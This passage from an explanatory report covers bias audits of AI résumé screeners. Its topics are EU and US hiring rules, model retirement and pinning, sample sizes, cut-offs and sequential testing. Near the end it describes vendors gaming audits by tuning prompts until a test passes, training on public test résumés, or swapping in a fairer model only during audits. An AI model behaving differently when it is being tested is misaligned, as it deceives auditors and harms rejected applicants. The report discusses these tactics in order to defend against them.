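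In the meantime, European applicants have some protection under existing discrimination law and under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts important decisions that software makes alone. But an applicant who suspects discrimination still needs evidence, some of which the postponed duties would have produced.

### Old tools and new models

The duties may not apply to many screeners even in December 2027. Under the new regulation, a tool already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are further copies of the same product. A vendor that launches a screener in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to new employers, while a competitor that launches a similar one in January 2028 would have to comply. Employers that use the older screener would also be exempt. For tools meant for public authorities, the deadline is August 2030.

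The regulation doesn't specify whether replacing a screener's language model is a significant design change. It probably should count, since the new model may judge every applicant differently. But that would give vendors a reason to keep a biased model, because they would lose their exemption by replacing it. Vendors that rent a model from a developer will have to replace it eventually, when the developer retires it. Vendors that run an open-weight model on their own computers could keep it for as long as customers will buy the product.

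### Permission to test for bias

An employer needs to know applicants' ethnicity to compare how often a screener selects people from different ethnic groups. The GDPR restricts the use of such data, along with data on health, religion and sexual orientation. The AI Act originally let vendors of high-risk tools use sensitive data in exceptional cases to find and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus extends this permission to employers, and to developers and users of other AI systems. The change doesn't affect audits by sex or age, because the GDPR's special categories of sensitive data don't include those traits.

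The permission already applies, but employers don't have to use it. Those that do must show that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. A paired-résumé audit with invented names doesn't require any real applicant's ethnicity, so a regulator might ask why the employer didn't use one. The employer could answer that a paired audit misses disparate impact.

Other conditions limit who can do the work. The employer must secure the data, delete them when it no longer needs them, and not give other parties access. Read strictly, the last condition could stop employers from pooling their records or giving them to an outside auditor. The EU's data protection authorities had asked for tight limits in January 2026, according to the National Law Review. Their caution is understandable, since a file of applicants' ethnicity and health could itself make discrimination easier. But small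 employers will struggle to get a clear result from their own applicants alone.

### State rules already in force

Some American states have kept or added rules. Illinois HB 3773, in force since January 1, 2026, makes it a civil rights violation to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in recruitment or hiring. It also requires employers to give notice that they use AI and bans using zip codes as a stand-in for protected traits, but it doesn't require an audit. Zip codes are only one of many clues to an applicant's race, as Gaebler and colleagues' test without names showed.

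California's employment regulations, in force since October 1, 2025, don't require a bias audit either, but they give employers a reason to run one. In a discrimination case, evidence of bias testing is relevant, including how good and how recent the test was, what it found and how the employer responded. An employer that tested its screener in February would have a weaker defence if the vendor replaced the model in June. Employers must also keep data from automated hiring tools for four years, which should help applicants who sue after a model is retired.

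Separate rules on automated decisions under California's privacy law start on January 1, 2027, the same day as Colorado's act. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that they apply only to businesses covered by the privacy law. Connecticut's CART Act, in effect since October 1, 2026, requires employers to disclose in certain layoff notices whether AI played a part, according to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. That disclosure may help laid-off workers, but it doesn't cover how a screener treats applicants.

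Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, made disparate-impact enforcement a low priority and directed the US attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that impose disparate-impact liability. The federal government can also challenge such laws in court, as it did in Colorado. Illinois's law looks more vulnerable to a challenge than Colorado's new act because the Illinois law directly prohibits discriminatory effects.

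Many employers don't know about the state rules. When SHRM surveyed HR professionals in states with such rules in December 2025, 57% were unaware of them. Awareness may have improved since Illinois's law took effect, and a company's lawyers may know about the rules even if its HR staff don't. But small businesses without an HR specialist probably know less. An employer that has never heard of Colorado's act can't violate it intentionally, so it is unlikely to be pursued by an attorney general who concentrates on intentional violations. It also won't tell rejected applicants that they can ask for a human review.

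## An audit that is rerun whenever the model changes

Colorado's new act won't require anyone to test a replacement model, but a vendor or employer can still choose to, often for less than $1,000 in model fees. It is harder to decide in advance which results would stop them from switching models.

Suppose the insurance company's screener scores claims analysts from 0 to 100 and advances those with at least 70. The developer announces that it will retire the underlying model in three months, and the vendor wants to move to the successor. The company asks for a test first, and they agree on these steps:

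1. Record the model version, prompt, settings and cut-off.
2. Set the largest callback gap they will accept.
3. Run a fixed set of paired résumés, with a positive control.
4. Repeat part of the set with other decision interfaces.
5. Compare the results with the old model's.
6. Release the new model, hold it for more testing, or stay with the old one.
7. Monitor how real applicants fare.

### What counts as a new version

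The record has to cover everything that could change a score, including the résumé parser and the job requirements. A change to any of these should trigger a rerun, even if the model stays the same. *Minimal But Conditional* concluded that the prompt can determine whether bias appears, so a reworded prompt counts as a new version. Facchini also recommends tying audits to model changes rather than to a fixed interval.

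The vendor can prevent some surprises by pinning the version, which means requesting a dated model instead of a general name. Facchini compared how much notice five companies promise before retiring a model with what they did for models in the start-up study:

| Company | Minimum notice promised | Notice given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large |
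| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement to check |
| Google | None for stable versions | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Together AI, which hosts other companies' models | 2 to 3 weeks | Only the removal date is known for DeepSeek-V3.1 |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice they had promised. None of the contracts Facchini read guaranteed that a model would stay the same, and most of the notice periods were in documentation that the companies can edit at any time. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash and eight weeks later, on October 8, 2026, began redirecting requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

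Pinning a model version doesn't prevent every change. Only Anthropic promised without restrictions that a pinned model would stay the same, but even that promise doesn't cover infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. In Facchini's test, Claude Fable 5.1's preference for founders from elite universities grew from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, although the version label in the responses always matched the one requested. Facchini couldn't establish the cause, but a vendor that checked only the label would have missed the change.

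Detecting a change in a model costs less than measuring its bias. Some developers let customers see the probability the model gave each word fragment in its answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used these probabilities to detect changes as small as one extra training step. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses ordinary customers with no special access and also aims to keep the cost low. A vendor could run a check like this every day and repeat the full audit when the check detects a change.

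These checks can miss small changes. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested whether a customer can tell when a service secretly answers some requests with a different model. Its test stopped early when the two were easy to tell apart, but when they differed only in temperature, it detected the switch within 200 requests in about 1% of trials. A change that small could still alter the outcome for applicants whose scores are close to the cut-off.

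### How many pairs the test needs

The number of pairs depends on the gap the company wants to detect and on how often a change of name changes the decision. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% significance level,

n ≈ 7.85 × D / g²

where *D* is the share of discordant pairs, *g* is the gap and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². In Gao and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5, 5.8% of pairs were discordant. At that rate, the company needs about 1,000 pairs to detect a gap of 2.1 percentage points and about 4,500 to detect a gap of one point.

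The new model may have a different rate. Across the fourteen models Gao and colleagues tested, the rate ranged from 2.3% for Gemma 4 31B to 15.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. Detecting a one-point gap could therefore take from 1,800 to 11,900 pairs. The auditor can run a few hundred pairs first to estimate the rate.

A set of 4,500 pairs will usually detect a one-point gap, but it may be too small to rule one out. Suppose the company will release the new model only if the whole 95% interval for the gap lies within one point of zero. A model with no true gap would need to be tested on about 6,100 pairs to have an 80% chance of passing, so the company uses 6,400.

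### Resetting the cut-off

A score of 70 from the new model may not mean the same as a 70 from the old one. Roy and colleagues found that the cut-off that best matched each model's own yes-or-no answers was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. A vendor that switched from MiniMax to DeepSeek and kept the same cut-off could reject many more or many fewer people.

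Before anyone sees the results by group, the vendor should choose a new cut-off that advances about the same share of ordinary résumés as the old one did. Otherwise it could try every cut-off from 50 to 80 and keep the one with the smallest gap between groups.

The auditor then runs 2,000 of the pairs as yes-or-no questions and has the model compare 1,000 pairs directly, in both orders. A gap that appears only in these extra tests is a reason to investigate, but it shouldn't automatically block the release. If the company made ten comparisons at the 5% level for each of four updates a year, even an unbiased screener would produce about two false alarms annually.

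### Release, hold or roll back

The vendor has the old model's answers on file. It runs the new model on the same 6,400 pairs, then deletes the claims experience from 500 of the résumés as a positive control. A positive gap in the table means white names did better.

| | Old model | New model | New model, revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the white name advanced | 190 | 262 | 201 |
| Only the Black name advanced | 182 | 134 | 189 |
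| Callback gap, points | +0.1 | +2.0 | +0.2 |
| 95% interval | −0.5 to +0.7 | +1.4 to +2.6 | −0.4 to +0.8 |
| Share advanced | 58% | 60% | 59% |
| Share advanced without claims experience | 21% | 24% | 22% |
| Decision | Keep for now | Reject | Release |

The control worked each time, so the screener was reading the résumés. The new model's whole interval was above the one-point limit, so the company rejected the model. If the interval had run from 0.5 to 1.7, the company would have held the release and tested more pairs. After the rejection, the vendor revised the prompt, and the auditor tested the revised version on 6,400 pairs that the vendor had never seen.

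The gap rose by 1.9 points with the switch from the old model, with an interval from 1.0 to 2.7. Comparing the two models combines the uncertainty of two tests, so detecting a one-point change takes about twice as many pairs as detecting a one-point gap. The comparison can't replace the fixed limit, because five updates could each add 0.3 points and look harmless next to the previous version, despite adding up to 1.5 points.

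The company can stay with the old model only until the developer retires it. If the revised prompt had failed too, the company would have needed another model that had already passed the test, or recruiters to read every application. After an unannounced change, the company may have no old version to go back to, so it needs a way to turn the screener off.

The test is quick to run. It needs about 25,700 requests: 12,800 for the main set, 6,400 to repeat one résumé from each pair under the same name, 500 for the control and 6,000 for the other interfaces. By comparison, Facchini sent 194,400 requests to six models in two days.

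The cost depends mainly on how much output the model produces. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a page in a software directory, lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, or half that for batched requests. If each request uses 1,500 input tokens and 500 output tokens, the whole test costs about $820, or $410 in batches. Customers can't turn off Astra's reasoning, which counts as output. If reasoning raised the output to 3,000 tokens per request, the test would cost about $3,400, or $1,700 in batches. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work, so a vendor could probably screen résumés for less. In most cases, staff time would cost more than the model.

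### Stopping early

An auditor can save requests by stopping as soon as the answer is clear, but an ordinary significance test doesn't allow this. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking the p-value will eventually get a significant result even if nothing is wrong. With ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%.

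Zhou and colleagues instead treat the audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets half on a bias towards white names and half on a bias towards Black names. After each discordant pair, the winning half grows by a third and the other shrinks by a third. If names make no difference, these bets break even on average, and the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The auditor can therefore check the total after every pair and report a bias if it reaches $20.

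With a bias like GPT-3.5's, the total would reach $20 after roughly 930 pairs on average, not many fewer than a fixed test needs. If the gap were four points and the share of discordant pairs stayed the same, about 350 would be enough. Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached a conclusion with only 20 observations, but they were looking for groups of cases in which a system performs badly, and a small callback gap takes much longer to detect. The betting test also can't show that a gap is negligible, so the company still has to run the full set before it releases a model.

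Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, studied the related problem of deciding whether a new version of a model is more accurate than the current one. They reused the current version's stored answers, so 256 new requests gave 256 comparisons instead of 128. Their test stopped once the remaining answers could not change the decision. When an update made the model worse, stopping early saved up to 71% of the requests.

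The researchers tried the method on two language tasks, producing the right form of a word and sorting bank customers' questions. It was 1.9 and 16.8 percentage points more accurate, respectively, than accepting every update. Those gains depend on how many bad updates the researchers included, and the method wasn't clearly more accurate than a new test with the same budget.

The insurance company could use the method to check whether the new model still picks the better-qualified candidate. But an update passes Chen and Li's test only if it is demonstrably better than the old model. When the old model is about to become unavailable, the company would be content with a new one that is about as good.

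### Waiting for real applicants

After the release, the company starts an outcome audit. Suppose the screener advances 10% of men and 8% of women, exactly at the four-fifths threshold. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the company needs about

(1.96 × √(2 × 0.09 × 0.91) + 0.84 × √(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92))² / 0.02² ≈ 3,200

applicants from each group. With 200 applicants a month, half of them women, that takes 32 months. A comparison by race could take even longer. If 15% of applicants are Black and the rest are white, the company needs about 12,600 applicants, or more than five years of applications, and missing demographic data would lengthen the wait.

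To detect the same two-point gap, a paired test needs about 1,140 pairs, or 2,280 résumés, while the outcome audit needs 6,400 real applicants. The paired test needs fewer because the two résumés in a pair have the same qualifications, which removes most of the random variation. Speed is the bigger advantage, because the auditor can create thousands of résumés in a day, while the company has to wait for people to apply. The company still needs the outcome audit because its real applicants differ in ways the auditor didn't think to put in the résumés.

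A company can shorten the wait by running stored applications through the new model before the switch, so that each applicant has a decision from both models. If the two models disagree about 3.5% of applicants, the company needs about 1,400 men and 1,400 women, or 14 months of applications, to detect a two-point change in the gap between men and women. This comparison measures only what the switch would change, so it will show no difference if both models are equally biased.

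*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that organisations should monitor models in use with alarms for abrupt changes. The insurance company's simplest alarm needs no data on race or sex. If the screener normally advances about 18 of 200 applicants a month and then advances 32, chance is unlikely to explain the increase. The company should then check whether the model, the job advert or the mix of applicants has changed.

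### Audits built by AI agents

Writing thousands of matched résumés by hand would take too long to repeat for every update. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, had AI agents write them. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026), one agent writes résumés without personal details, including some that clearly don't fit the job. It then adds details that suggest traits such as sex, age or disability. Other software ranks the résumés and marks each result as pass, investigate or fail.

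The unqualified candidates are a good addition to the test. A screener could avoid penalising a group by raising all its members' scores, and a test with only qualified candidates might miss that unqualified members were also passing.

Yashwant and colleagues tested the system on 100 candidates for five jobs, with nine altered versions of each candidate. Scores, shortlists and error rates stayed within their limits for every version. Two measures of ranking gave borderline results, one of them even for the résumés without added traits.

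These results are weak evidence that the matching software is fair. Every altered version changed two to four traits at once, so the test can't separate the effect of age from that of, say, a long commute. Some versions also added a language, which may be a real qualification. At GPT-3.5's rate of discordant pairs, only about six of the 100 pairs for each version would have different outcomes.

A more serious flaw in the ranking method is that the software ranked each altered résumé only against other candidates' résumés with the same alterations. If it had taken ten points off every older woman's score, their order and the shortlist would have stayed the same. Only the comparison of scores could have detected the penalty. An employer could keep the agents, which solve a real problem, and rank the altered résumés alongside the originals.

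### When the vendor knows the test

A test that never changes becomes easier to pass. If the résumés are public, a developer may include them in a model's training text, even by accident. A vendor can also keep adjusting its prompt until the result looks good. Suppose the vendor tries ten prompts, each with a true gap of one point. Each has about a 2.5% chance of passing the insurance company's test by luck, so if the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 22%.

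Chen and Li's guarantee against false approvals has the same weakness. It assumes that the developer decided how to make each update before seeing the test questions, and they give an example where it fails because someone used the questions to choose an update. The auditor should therefore keep a fixed set of pairs for comparing versions, but approve a release only after testing it on new pairs the vendor hasn't seen.

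Vendors can also choose what to test. Nghiem and colleagues warn that a company could audit only the factual sentences in its résumé summaries and leave out the less stable assessments. To prevent this, the hiring company can specify the main test, the groups and the limit in its contract before the vendor runs any tests.

### Who checks the auditor

Even a well-designed test depends on the auditor, whom the vendor or employer usually pays. Gerchick and colleagues describe the risk of "opinion shopping", in which a company tries several auditors until one gives a favourable result. They suggest licensing auditors and paying rewards to people who find bias, as software companies do for security flaws. They also want employers to register an audit with the enforcement agency before using a tool. That would make bad results harder to hide, especially if employers had to register the audit before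 knowing its outcome. An agency could go further by assigning the auditor and collecting the fee itself.

An auditor may be able to measure bias without seeing the model's internal workings. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers with known gaps between two groups and tested how well an auditor could estimate those gaps. More test queries and computing power improved the estimates more than access to the classifiers' internal workings did. But that access was decisive when the auditor had to detect whether a developer had swapped in the model's answer to a different question. The classifiers were far simpler than language models, so the results are only a rough guide.

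If these findings hold for résumé screening models, an honest vendor could keep its model secret and still allow a good audit, as long as it permits enough test runs. To guard against a dishonest vendor, the insurance company could send the test résumés through its normal application system, mixed in with real ones, and remove them before recruiters see them. This would make it harder for the vendor to use a fairer model just for the audit.

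Outside researchers don't have that option, because they need the company's permission to use its product. Even testing a bare model can be risky. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) reports that developers' terms of service often prohibit safety research, which leaves researchers open to bans or legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour to protect independent testing done in the public interest.

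*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a different safe harbour, for the companies under audit. A company that found a violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it promptly and fixed it could receive a smaller penalty or none. Both proposals concern advanced AI in general. In hiring, the second could give vendors a reason to publish bad results instead of having lawyers keep them private, as Workday did. But it should reduce only government penalties, because rejected applicants would otherwise lose compensation whenever a vendor disclosed its mistakes.

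### Employers with few applicants

A shop with 20 applicants a month, half of them women, would need almost 27 years to collect the 6,400 applicants required for the outcome audit above. The vendor could instead pool its customers' records, provided the auditor compares men and women within each employer before combining the results.

The paired test needs no real applicants, so the vendor can run it once on each new model and share the results with every customer. The shop then has to check only what it changed, such as its own job requirements or cut-off. If it can't run that check, it can keep the settings the vendor tested and have someone read the applications the screener would reject. At 20 applications a month and ten minutes each, the reading takes less than three and a half hours a month.
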